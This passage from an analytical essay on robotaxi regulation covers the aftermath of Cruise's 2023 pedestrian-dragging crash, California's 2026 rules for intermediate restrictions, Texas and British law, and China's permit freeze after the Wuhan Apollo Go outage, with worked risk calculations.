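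The suspension applied only in California, but two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every city where it operated (Fortune, 2023). In early November it recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay in place after a similar crash. The fleet cap and the suspension had not corrected the fault. The recall did, about a month after the crash, but it could not resolve the DMV's complaint about disclosure.

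### Investigations, penalties and closure

The day after the suspension, Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It concluded that Cruise had not intentionally deceived regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

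That conclusion deserves some caution, since the firm was working for the companies under investigation. In the report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the commission, the lawyers acknowledge that they interviewed no regulators and relied mainly on employees' recollections and internal documents. They also left the question of the cars' safety to engineers. Still, they published much that embarrassed their clients, including the decision not to mention the dragging.

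The Public Utilities Commission accused Cruise of withholding information and misleading the public. Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024), and in June 2024 the commission approved a settlement of $112,500. That September, Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA, a binding settlement that required it to pay $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports and to give the agency regular figures on its fleet and mileage. San Francisco had requested similar data from the commission in January 2023.

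In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. The admission went further than the law firm's account of bad judgment and poor coordination, at least for the written report to NHTSA.

Meanwhile Cruise had begun a cautious return outside California. In April 2024 it put cars back on the road in Phoenix with human drivers, and in May it let the software drive there with a safety driver on board. It then extended supervised driving to Dallas and Houston. In the autumn it brought a few cars back to the San Francisco Bay Area under the safety-driver permit the DMV had left in place. Cruise largely set this sequence itself, much as Uber had in Pittsburgh.

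Cruise never reached the driverless stage again. On December 10, 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and use the technology for driver assistance in its own cars. The California State Assembly incorrectly dates the announcement to October. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the suspension was probably not the only cause. But the suspension did far more commercial damage than the fines, which totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent roughly $10 billion on the business.

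The DMV never restored the driverless permits, so its condition for doing so was never tested. It would have had to decide what evidence could show that a company had become candid with its regulators, since mileage figures and software fixes could not.

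## 2024 to April 2026: California writes intermediate restrictions into law

The California DMV had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet in 2023 because it had no power to order anything milder than a suspension. In April 2025 it proposed adding "incremental enforcement measures" for incidents that do not require a full suspension (California DMV, *Notice of Proposed Action*, 2025). The proposal drew 80 written comments, and 30 people spoke at a public hearing that June. The department revised the text twice and adopted the rules in April 2026. The rules also implement AB 1777, a 2024 state law that lets police report a driverless car's traffic violations.

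### Four restrictions and an open list

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for vehicles in public use lists four restrictions in section 228.22. The department may:

- reduce the number of vehicles a company runs each day
- shrink the operational design domain, for instance by area, road type or weather
- shorten the hours of operation
- require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle

The department can cut the fleet in a single area, so a problem in San Francisco need not reduce service in Los Angeles. The section sets no minimum or maximum for any cut. Restrictions are also "not limited to" these four, so the department could order a company with a fault like Cruise's to keep its cars still after a collision. A parallel section covers vehicles in testing.

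The fourth item combines two quite different measures. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for test vehicles contains the definitions for both sets of rules. It defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who watches the road and can take over immediately, but it does not define "support personnel". An attendant who looks after passengers and talks to the police might count as support personnel, but would prevent few crashes, and would shorten an immobilization only if qualified to drive the car away.

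Until the department acts, the rules limit fleet size less strictly than other parts of a company's operations. A company needs approval to add a road type, an area or more hours, or to raise its top speed by more than 15 mph, but not to put more cars of an approved model on the road. It may describe its expected fleet size in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. But the rules do not make that figure a ceiling.

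### Thirty days' notice, or none

The two procedures in sections 228.24 and 228.26 cover suspension and revocation as well as restrictions, so the department does not have to switch to a slower or faster one when it chooses a milder measure.

| | Ordinary procedure | Immediate procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days, in writing | None |
| Main grounds | Unreasonable risk; incorrect or misleading information; failure to answer a request for information; breach of the deployment rules | Imminent hazard; misrepresented safety information; undisclosed automated functions; an open federal recall |
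| Deadline to request a hearing | 10 days after receiving the order, for a hearing before it takes effect | 5 days after receiving the order |
| Hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| Effect while the company waits | The department must postpone the order if it has not decided in time | The order stays in force |

Some conduct fits both categories. A company that leaves a crucial fact out of a crash report may have given misleading information, which requires 30 days' notice, or misrepresented safety information, which allows immediate action. The department decides which description to use. It had suspended Cruise immediately for misrepresenting safety information and because it found the cars unsafe.

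The hearing gives a company limited protection. The department's director, or a department officer or employee the director appoints, conducts it, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite wanted appeals to go to independent courts. The hearing covers only the grounds listed in section 228.24, so a company can dispute that its cars are dangerous but may not be able to argue that the department should have cut the fleet by 30% instead of 50%. An immediate order could also be in force for 26 days before the hearing starts, if the company uses its full five days and the department its full 21.

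The wording creates two further problems. Section 228.22 ties immediate restrictions on public service to the hazard from a company's "testing", a word apparently carried over from the testing rules. This probably doesn't weaken the power, because section 228.24 covers hazards from deployment. The second problem is harder to resolve. After any restriction, a company must stop deploying "affected" vehicles until the department has checked its account of the repair. If the department has halved a fleet in which every car runs the same software, it is unclear which cars are affected. Read literally, the provision could turn a partial cut into a complete stop. It makes more sense to read it as barring only what the restriction forbids.

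### What makes a hazard imminent

The California DMV defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur or get worse unless the department restricts or stops operations before finishing its investigation. The DMV gives no percentage for "substantial" and does not require that anyone has already been hurt.

Because the definition refers to the time an investigation takes, the likelihood depends on how much the fleet drives in the meantime. If a fault causes severe injuries at a rate of r per mile, the fleet drives m miles a day and the investigation takes t days, then:

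chance of at least one severe injury = 1 − e^(−r × m × t)

Suppose a fault causes one severe injury per 10 million miles and the investigation takes 30 days. A fleet that drives 550,000 miles a day, roughly Waymo's national pace in the spring of 2026, has an 81% chance of at least one such injury in that time. A fleet of 50 cars that each drive 100 miles a day has a 1.5% chance. On this reading, the same fault is an imminent hazard in the first company's cars but not in the second's, even though the cars are equally dangerous per mile.

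The definition also supports a second reading, in which the department could ask how likely an injury is each time a car encounters the situation it handles badly. A small fleet whose cars ignore red lights would then qualify, as most people would expect.

The choice of restriction also matters. Under the same formula, halving the larger fleet would reduce the chance of an injury only from 81% to 56%. If the fault arises on only one type of road, keeping the cars off those roads would bring the chance close to zero while the rest of the service continued. Completing the investigation in one week instead of 30 days would reduce the chance for the full fleet to about 32%.

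If a risk is unreasonable but not imminent, the cars can keep running during the 30 days' notice. The department can still ask the company to accept a voluntary restriction during that time, as it did with Cruise. It now has more leverage because it can order a similar limit if the company refuses.

### An open federal recall

The department can act immediately, without finding an imminent hazard itself, if a company's vehicles are subject to an open NHTSA recall of the automated driving system. When a company files a federal defect report, it must send the department a copy the same day, so the state learns of the recall at once.

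A suspension on this ground may cover only the recalled vehicles. An ordinary car maker's recall could involve a few thousand cars from one factory, but every car in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software, so a recall can cover the whole fleet.

The definitions do not specify when a recall is open. Pony.ai had updated all its affected cars months before its 2022 recall, so nothing was left to repair when the recall began. A suspension would have made little sense, and the rule does not require one, since the department "may" act. This ground for suspension is most useful when a company has identified a defect but has no remedy ready. It could also give a company a reason to finish its update before filing the defect report, which would help safety if the company worked faster but harm it if the company only filed later.

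### What companies have to report

The new reports supply much of the evidence for a restriction. They differ between testing and public service:

| Report | What counts | Testing | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Crashes in California that the federal order of June 2025 covers | Yes, on the federal deadlines | Yes, on the federal deadlines |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops and needs a person to drive it, or a remote driver if it has no manual controls | Yes, for driverless tests | Quarterly |
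| System failures | A malfunction keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and a person in the driver's seat takes over | Monthly, for tests with a driver | Quarterly, only for systems that need a person ready to take over |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Monthly | No |
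| Miles | Miles each vehicle drives in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |

The California DMV replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures, which leave out precautionary and routine takeovers. This removes much of the noise from the old count, but it can also remove useful warnings. If a driver brakes because the car is about to hit a cyclist, and the company decides the software did not malfunction, the event may not count as a system failure. The company makes that judgment first, just as companies previously judged whether safety required a disengagement.

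Under the braking definition, a car slowing at 5 meters per second squared needs 0.6 seconds to lose the required 3 meters per second, and a car slowing at 6 needs 0.5 seconds. The half-second minimum therefore affects only braking harder than 6 meters per second squared, where it excludes very short jolts.

The department limited these reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. Yet almost half of Waymo's crashes in the insurance institute's study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, where the company does not have to report hard braking even in tests. The department also dropped a proposal that companies explain what caused each braking event and what they had done about it, after companies complained that people would have to review the events by hand.

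A company applying to begin public service must submit a year of hard-braking records. Regular hard-braking reports then stop for vehicles in that service. The department can compare the new service's crashes and immobilizations with those during testing, but it gets no routine data showing whether hard braking increased after the public began using the cars.

Companies have to report less about privately owned cars. To protect the owners, companies can leave out the time, place and vehicle identification number when they report an immobilization or system failure. That is reasonable for a family's car, but it would make a local fault harder to find if such cars became common.

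### Slow reports and missing places

Quarterly reports are too slow to trigger a quick restriction. If cars in a fleet of 100 had to be retrieved as often as Cruise's were in 2023, a sequential test could detect a doubling of that rate in about 12 days, but the department would receive the figures only once a quarter. The department first proposed monthly reports of immobilizations in public service, then changed them to quarterly reports, which it said would minimize disruption to companies' operations.

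The reports also give much more detail on where incidents happen than on where the cars drive. A company must report the latitude and longitude of each immobilization to four decimal places, or about 11 meters, but only the total mileage of each vehicle. If 20 cars stalled in downtown Oakland, the department would know where each one stopped but not whether the fleet had driven 10,000 miles there or a million.

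The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2025) had asked that every deployment permit require companies to report mileage by area, type of road and time of day. It wanted to calculate rates of collisions, injuries, deaths, immobilizations and disengagements, all of which vary with where and when a car drives. The department can now restrict a service by the same three categories, and this mileage would help it decide whether a company's cars are more dangerous on freeways or at night.

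Mileage totals for each vehicle help a little. If a car always works from a depot in Los Angeles, it probably drove its miles there. But the totals do not show which roads it used or at what hour.

SFCTA cited AB 3061, a bill the governor had vetoed over its implementation timetable, as a model for better reporting. The authority also wanted the same data from testing and public service, but the final rules do not require this for hard braking.

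### Notices from the police

Some information reaches the department much faster. Since July 1, 2026 (some accounts incorrectly say January), police officers have been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The form records the alleged violation, the time and place, the license plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself.

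The company must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it. If the car's driving reasonably seemed to pose a danger or a risk of injury to others, the officer can shorten this to 24 hours by marking the notice for priority review. An officer who does not stop the car must send copies of the notice to the company and the department within 72 hours of the incident.

The draft had counted these periods from the time the officer issued the notice, but companies persuaded the department to count them from receipt, arguing that a notice could take days to arrive by mail. After a traffic stop, however, the officer may leave the notice with the car's registration papers, where nobody is on board to see it. A company that never receives the notice has no duty to report it. The department relies on companies to keep their addresses current and the place for documents in each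 car accessible.

Nuro, a self-driving vehicle developer, had asked for notices to be delivered electronically to both the company and the department, and for a formal dispute process. The department kept the paper form as an option and said a company could contest a notice by meeting with department staff. A notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe. This is fair to the company, since an officer can misread what a car was doing, but it means that even a long series of notices does not automatically affect a permit.

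AB 1777 also lets emergency officials mark out an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes of receiving it. The deadline covers only sending the instruction, so a car caught in traffic may take longer to leave. Nuro had called a two-minute deadline for leaving the area impractical. Companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. If a car enters a closed area, the company can face a restriction or suspension, depending on the circumstances, according to Sierra Daily News. San Francisco's firefighters had no such procedure when Cruise's cars got in their way in 2022 and 2023.

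### From a red light to a restriction

The following invented case shows how these parts fit together, with the department's choices numbered.

For example, an officer in Oakland sees a driverless car run a red light at 10 p.m. on a Monday. She stops it, fills out a notice, marks it for priority review and leaves it in the car. The company finds the notice at the depot at 6 a.m. on Tuesday and has 24 hours to forward it. If she had let the car go without a notice, the case might have ended there.

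The department can treat the notice as an isolated event or look into it (choice 1). To investigate quickly, the department sends a Preliminary Information Notice, a request for early facts about an incident. It could also have sent one without a police notice, based on a credible report from a city or a member of the public, or on an online video.

A company normally has a "reasonable time" to reply. The department can set a shorter deadline if it believes an imminent hazard may exist (choice 2), and the rules give running a red light as an example. It might, for example, ask for a reply by Friday with video, the software version, any planned repair and a list of all similar incidents. The list matters most because it can show that one officer's observation is part of a pattern.

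The company replies that its 300 cars have run six red lights in the two weeks since a software update, all of them after dark. If each car drives 100 miles a day, that is one violation every 70,000 miles. Nobody has been hurt, and the company expects to have a fix in three weeks. The department must now judge whether the risk is acceptable, unreasonable or an imminent hazard (choice 3), and it can't decide this from the number of red lights alone.

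If the department decides the following Monday that the risk is unreasonable, it must give 30 days' notice, and the company's fix should arrive before the restriction begins. For a fault that a company can repair remotely, the ordinary procedure mainly sets a deadline for the repair. If the department finds an imminent hazard, it can restrict the cars that day.

It also chooses the kind of limit and its size (choice 4). Halving the fleet would probably halve the number of red lights the cars run. Ending service at dusk would prevent nearly all of these violations and leave daytime service unchanged. Section 228.22 somewhat favors the second option, since it describes these measures as a way to "address or mitigate the precipitating issue", but it does not require the narrowest effective limit.

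Three weeks later the company submits data on the new software, and the department decides whether it is satisfied (choice 5). The rules don't specify what evidence is enough, so the department could accept simulations or ask for results from night tests with a driver on board.

If the company had ignored the request for information, the department could have imposed a restriction for that alone, after 30 days' notice. If the company had hidden some of the six violations, the department could have acted immediately for misrepresentation, even if it had judged the driving tolerable.

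### How a restriction ends, and what industry obtained

Manufacturers had complained that the draft gave them no clear way to resume operating after showing they had fixed a problem, and the department agreed. Under the final text, a company can submit data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies behind a restriction, and the department "shall" lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The department cannot keep the restriction for unrelated reasons, such as a new complaint about noise, without repeating the procedure.

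The protection is weaker than the word "shall" suggests, because the department has no deadline for reviewing the data and the rules set no performance target or trial period for the company to meet. Outsiders get even less, since the sections on restrictions do not require the department to publish the company's data or explain why it accepted them. A company must tell the owners of affected vehicles about a restriction and the reason for it, but in most robotaxi services the owner is the company or a business partner.

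It can also be easier for a company to regain permission to use a type of road after a restriction than to get it in the first place. A company with ordinary cars must complete at least 25,000 test miles to add a road type to its permit, but it needs only data that satisfy the department to have a restriction lifted. The lower requirement is sensible if the fault was narrow and the company has a long record on those roads, but it is harder to defend if the fault showed that the original testing had missed something important.

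Industry won several other changes that affect how restrictions begin. By default, the draft gave companies 72 hours to provide preliminary facts and 10 days to answer a fuller Request for Information. Companies said this was too little time to investigate, and the department replaced both deadlines with a requirement to make a good-faith effort to respond within a reasonable time. It also cut the list of incidents that could prompt a fuller request, after companies argued that such requests should rest on substantiated reports. In the testing rules, it removed affiliates from the parties whose conduct could lead to a company losing its permit.

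These changes give companies more time and require the department to make more judgments. With a fixed deadline, it would have been obvious when a company was late. Now the department has to argue that a company took an unreasonable amount of time before it can treat a slow reply as a ground for a restriction.

The truck developers Aurora, Gatik and Kodiak objected to a rule that keeps large autonomous trucks off most local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. They wanted each company's safety case to determine where its trucks could go. The department kept the rule, citing the complexity of residential areas and school zones, even though these trucks had not yet caused any harm on California's local roads.

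### Numbers for getting in, but not for being held back

The rules do set testing thresholds for companies that want to expand. In its *Request for Comments on AV Draft Regulations*, the California DMV had asked the public how many months and miles of testing a company should complete before moving to the next permit. Under the final rules, a company with ordinary cars must drive 50,000 test miles before it can apply to serve the public. A maker of heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one. It can complete most of those miles in other states.

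Kodiak called the mileage thresholds arbitrary and asked for a case-by-case evaluation. The department replied that it had based the figure for ordinary cars on the testing records of companies it had already approved. The NRC had similarly based its first threshold on what most plants had achieved, but that threshold was a limit on poor performance rather than a minimum amount of driving like California's. A company can reach 50,000 miles with any number of crashes and still apply, although the department will examine the crashes before it approves the application.

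The 50,000-mile distance is also too short to show that a car is safe. A fleet with no injury crashes over that distance could, at the 95% confidence limit, still have a true rate of 60 per million miles, about nine times Waymo's estimate for human drivers in San Francisco. SFCTA likewise argued that because the entry thresholds are low, only public service produces enough events to assess safety. If so, the restrictions that follow matter more than the initial test, but they are not defined numerically.

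Two members of the public proposed a "strike system", in which a company with more than three accidents would face a public hearing and could lose its service. The California DMV rejected this as a "rigid, event count threshold". It said it could respond directly to dangerous patterns or incidents without "numeric caps or fixed event triggers", and that strikes belonged to a system for disciplining human drivers.

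The department was right about strikes, because a fixed count mostly measures the size of the fleet. Even if only injury crashes counted, a fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles would have its fourth such crash after about 6 million miles. Waymo drives that far in 11 days, while a company with 50 cars would take more than three years. The smaller company could therefore be several times as dangerous per mile and still go much longer without a hearing.

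That argument does not apply to a rate. San Francisco had proposed in 2023 that fleets grow in steps tied to measured performance, and a regulator could also reduce fleets that exceeded a set number of immobilizations per 10,000 miles. Publishing that limit would let companies know in advance what to avoid. It would also make it harder for officials to go easy on a popular or powerful company, and let the public see when they had. The San Francisco agencies that joined SFMTA's June 2025 letter welcomed the department's clearer enforcement powers, but those powers do not guarantee that the department will act.

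The strongest argument for discretion is that it lets the department act on rare faults. A rule that allowed restrictions only above a certain incident rate would have prevented the department from acting when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Frequent software changes would also make a fixed limit hard to keep up to date.

A regulator can combine a fixed trigger with discretion, as the NRC does when a White indicator leads only to an extra inspection. California could require a Preliminary Information Notice whenever a company's rate of immobilizations doubled, and let the department decide whether to impose a restriction. The department would first need monthly figures on miles and immobilizations from public service. It had proposed collecting the immobilization figures monthly but dropped the proposal.

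## 2024 to 2026: Texas, Britain and China choose different steps

While California was still revising its draft in 2025, Texas passed a law that lets its motor vehicle department restrict driverless cars. The power resembles California's, but a Texas company gets time to repair a fault before any restriction begins, and the department has no emergency procedure for dangerous driving. Britain's 2024 law has an urgent procedure and a demanding safety standard, but most of the law was not yet in force a year later. In April 2026, China reportedly stopped issuing new permits to all robotaxi companies after one company's cars broke down.

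### Texas: time to repair before a restriction

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a state authorization for anyone who carries passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. Operating without one is a misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense. To apply, a company states in writing that its vehicles are registered and insured, and that they can obey traffic law, meet federal standards, record data and come to a stable stop if the system fails. It also gives the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The motor vehicle department "shall approve" any complete application. The law sets no minimum test mileage, and an authorization is free and never expires, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

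Texas DMV can restrict or suspend a company only after finding that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that operating it endangers the public. The second finding requires that the vehicle has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The department considers itself unlikely to act below that threshold. Most of San Francisco's complaints about Cruise in 2022 and 2023 would have fallen below it, because incidents such as a car blocking a bus for 13 minutes rarely injure anyone.

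The statute refers to a single vehicle, which makes "likely" hard to apply to software. If a fault causes one serious injury per 10 million miles in a fleet of 500 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, one car has a 0.4% chance of causing such an injury in a year, but the fleet has an 84% chance. A 0.4% chance isn't "likely", so the department would have to judge the risk across the whole fleet to act before someone is hurt. The singular wording also leaves it unclear whether "restrictions on the operation of the vehicle" could include a fleet cap, since a cap doesn't change how any one car operates.

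The procedure gives the company several chances to avoid or delay a restriction:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The department sends a notice with its evidence and the action it intends to take | None set |
| The company corrects the fault and certifies that it has done so | A "reasonable period", which the department sets and can extend |
| If the company fails to do this, the department issues a decision | None set |
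| The company can ask the department to review the decision | 10 days |
| The department completes the review, and any restriction it upholds takes effect | 10 days |
| The company can ask for a hearing | 10 days |
| A separate agency, the State Office of Administrative Hearings, hears the case | Within 60 days of the final determination |

If the department allows 30 days for the repair and the company uses the full review period, the cars can run unrestricted for 50 days after the notice. In the example above, the chance of at least one serious injury in that time is 22%. California's department can restrict a fleet the same day if it finds an imminent hazard.

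In Texas, the department can immediately suspend a company's authorization if the company doesn't update its contact details within 30 days of a material change or ignores a request for a current document. A car running over a pedestrian is not a ground for immediate suspension. The statute also doesn't make misleading the department about a crash a ground for restriction, although that was half of California's case against Cruise.

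Companies have better protection in Texas once a restriction is in force. The hearing takes place outside the department, and a company can then go to court. If the hearing does not happen in time, the restriction ends automatically. The department describes this deadline differently from the law, counting the 60 days from its request for a hearing, which can come up to 20 days after the final determination. If it scheduled a hearing on that basis, a restriction could end before the evidence was heard.

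The condition for lifting a restriction is also clearer than California's. The department must promptly lift the restriction once the company has corrected the fault and certified this with an explanation, for example of what it adjusted in the driving system. The law doesn't require test results or a trial period. The department could dispute whether the fault is gone, but it would have little data of its own to support this, because the law doesn't require regular reports of miles, immobilizations or hard braking.

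Texas relies heavily on people outside the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to notice problems. Police can ticket the authorization holder for a driverless car's traffic violations, and the department opened an online complaint process when enforcement began, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Cities can complain but can't regulate the cars.

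Texas has been able to enforce the authorization requirement only since May 28, 2026, and the department's description of the program lists no companies that the department has restricted. Companies may still limit their service in Texas because of decisions made elsewhere. For example, Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets after California acted, according to Weaver (2026), in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*.

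### Britain: the careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* focuses more on defining how safe the vehicles must be. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The secretary must consult businesses, road users and road safety groups, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement. This gives safety groups part of the role that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for them, in setting the standard but not in deciding individual cases.

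The standard is harder to meet than Waymo's average-driver benchmark, and much harder to measure, because nobody publishes a crash rate for careful drivers. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's benchmark, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 64%. Waymo would still pass easily, but a fleet with only 30% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark would fail.

The Act requires the government to monitor how authorized vehicles perform on the road. To assess whether they drive carefully, the government will need to consider conduct as well as crash rates, such as how much space a car leaves a cyclist. A separate legal test is whether a vehicle drives with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. Infractions give an earlier signal than crashes, but someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

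Authorizations can have conditions from the start. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's guide to the statute, gives the example of a vehicle that passes the test only on motorways in daylight. The government can therefore impose an intermediate restriction by changing those conditions, which the Act calls "varying" the authorization.

The Act provides three milder sanctions. A compliance notice requires a company to take specified action by a deadline, a redress notice requires it to make amends to the people its failure affected, and a monetary penalty is a fine. A compliance notice can specify a result and leave the method to the company. Under the Act, action includes refraining from something, so a notice could require a company to keep its cars off the road in heavy rain, much like a limit on the operational design domain.

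These notices aren't suited to emergencies because the government must first send a notice of intent with the proposed terms and its reasons, then consider the company's response. There is also an ordinary procedure for varying, suspending or withdrawing an authorization, but Schedule 1 of the Act provides a shorter one when the need to suspend is too urgent for it. The heading of the shorter procedure also covers temporary variation, so an urgent case need not lead to suspension.

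A single traffic infraction can be grounds for varying, suspending or withdrawing an authorization. Read literally, this would let the government suspend a whole fleet because one car crossed a line on the road. The main safeguard is an appeal to an independent tribunal. A company can appeal on grounds including that the infraction did not happen, that the government made a mistake of fact or procedure, or that the decision was unreasonable. On the last ground, it could argue that a suspension was excessive because a lower speed limit would have been enough. California's hearing rules do not clearly allow that argument.

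The Act also separates the company responsible for how a vehicle drives from the licensed operator that looks after it when nobody on board is in charge. A regulator could then act against an operator that takes two hours to rescue passengers even if the driving software is sound. This division of responsibility will matter for services that involve several companies. FintecDaily reported that Baidu's Apollo Go began road tests in London with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Freenow in late July 2026 and plans to serve the public in 2027.

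Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but only the general provisions in Part 7 took effect then. Almost everything else still needed secondary legislation, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025). In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so the British design has no enforcement record to compare with California's. The Department for Transport has also published *Automated vehicles and sanctions systems*, research by the polling company Ipsos on how regulators in other sectors use sanctions.

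### The Wuhan outage

Apollo Go's cars stopped in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. Most reports put the number at 100 or more. Police made a preliminary finding of a system failure and reported no injuries.

FintecDaily reported that one passenger's car turned a corner and stopped soon after setting off. The screen showed a message that help would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed an emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed the network and offered a refund. The doors still opened, so the passenger walked away. The system cut off several emergency calls from another passenger, who needed more than 20 attempts to reach customer service by phone, according to 凤凰网.

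A company that can handle one stalled car may be unable to handle a hundred at once, so its average response time on ordinary days is a poor guide to how it would cope with a simultaneous failure. If ten crews each needed 14 minutes per car, Cruise's average response time in 2023, they would take two hours and twenty minutes to reach the last of 100 cars, not counting delays from the traffic jams the cars had caused.

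An industry insider thought that the cars had probably run a safety check and stopped by design, as Waymo's had during a power cut in San Francisco the previous December. Baidu has not confirmed this. If so, the cars did roughly what regulators ask. Texas, for instance, requires every authorized vehicle to be able to come to a stable stop when its system fails. That makes sense for one car with a broken sensor, but when a shared network fails, cars following the same rule can block main roads across a city.

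Because the outage caused no serious injury, the department in Texas would have had to show that one was likely, then give Baidu time to correct the fault. British law might allow faster action, because cars that obstruct a road may be committing traffic infractions. In Wuhan, Apollo Go stopped taking orders the next day. Its customer service confirmed the pause but did not make clear whether the company or the city had decided on it.

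Cars reappeared in stages. Residents began posting videos of them in early July, and some of the cars had safety drivers. By August 3, passengers could book rides in three districts, though some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. Whatever the authorities required, the visible sequence resembled Uber's return in Pittsburgh, with human supervision first and public rides limited to a smaller area.

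### A freeze on new permits

At a meeting on April 14, China's ministries for industry, policing and transport told local governments to inspect their robotaxi programs, correct problems and prepare better for emergencies. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the ministries also planned safety evaluations at national, local and company level. *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026), an official summary of the meeting, mentions no halt to permits.

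Bloomberg reported the halt two weeks later, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to its report, carried in The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities, and it was unclear how long this would last. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the three ministries did not answer questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Permits later resumed, which makes the freeze more plausible, but no published order sets out its terms.

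Robotaxi companies not involved in the outage kept their existing services. Pony.ai was operating normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and continued preparing for two more cities. WeRide also reported normal service. Both companies' shares still fell by about 2% on the day of the report, while Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9%.

Bloomberg was also the first to report the end of the freeze, again citing unnamed sources. Its report in The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), dated July 24, said that officials had finished an industry-wide review in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. Momenta, one of the first companies to benefit, had announced its Shenzhen test permit three days earlier. Tessier reported that each city still had to make its own safety assessment and that the new permits allowed testing but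 not commercial service without human supervision.

Meanwhile, Shenzhen was making expansion easier. It had revised its rules to sort roads into tiers and support fully driverless tests, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026), and was considering opening the whole city to robotaxis. A tiered system could let officials add roads in order of difficulty and close one tier after an incident. But because the cause of the outage was still secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the new permits depended on fixing it.

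China had paused permits over Baidu before. Wuhan residents protested in 2024 that the company's Apollo Go service would take taxi drivers' jobs, and regulators froze approvals late that year to calm them. Permits resumed in early 2025. Regulators may have good reasons to slow a change that threatens many people's work, but companies can't prepare for a freeze, or show that they have met its conditions, if it can follow either a software failure or a labor protest.

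China had rules for removing individual companies from at least one program. A national pilot guide by four Chinese ministries devotes one of its four parts to suspension and exit. The authorities could therefore have restricted only Baidu, and restricting other companies needs a separate justification.

### Restricting companies that had no incident

A freeze on fleet growth reduces exposure slowly, so it is the wrong measure if the existing cars are already dangerous. If companies that had no incident ran 3,000 cars between them and added 10% each month, they would accumulate 9,930 car-months of driving over three months. A freeze would lower that to 9,000, a reduction of only 9%, while halving their fleets would halve exposure on the first day. The effect of the freeze grows with time, and after three months the fleets would be 25% smaller than without it.

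A freeze on fleet size suits risks that grow faster than the fleet. A hundred stalled cars can do more than ten times the damage of ten, because they block the detours as well as the main road and keep rescue crews at one site from reaching another. A freeze keeps that potential damage from growing, but a cap on how many cars in one city may depend on the same cloud platform would do so more precisely and let companies grow elsewhere.

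The strongest reason for including other companies is that they may share the fault. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes, it included airlines that had had no accidents with the aircraft, because they flew the same design, but it did not ground Airbus's planes. Robotaxi companies write their own software, so a programming error at one is poor evidence of the same error at another. They are more likely to share design choices, such as relying on a remote connection or stopping in the lane when the software can't resolve a situation. Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco suggests that such weaknesses aren't confined to Baidu.

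How likely a shared fault must be depends on what the delay costs. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Suppose the frozen companies' cars are normally just as much safer, and let p be the probability that they share the fault. Stopping their growth then prevents more injury crashes than it causes only if:

extra injury crashes per million miles from the fault > 3.1 ÷ p

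If p is 10%, the fault would have to cause 31 extra injury crashes per million miles, about eight times the human rate in Waymo's comparison, but only about 3.4 if p is 90%. Police reported no injuries in the stoppage, so on injuries alone it is weak support for freezing other companies that probably don't share its cause.

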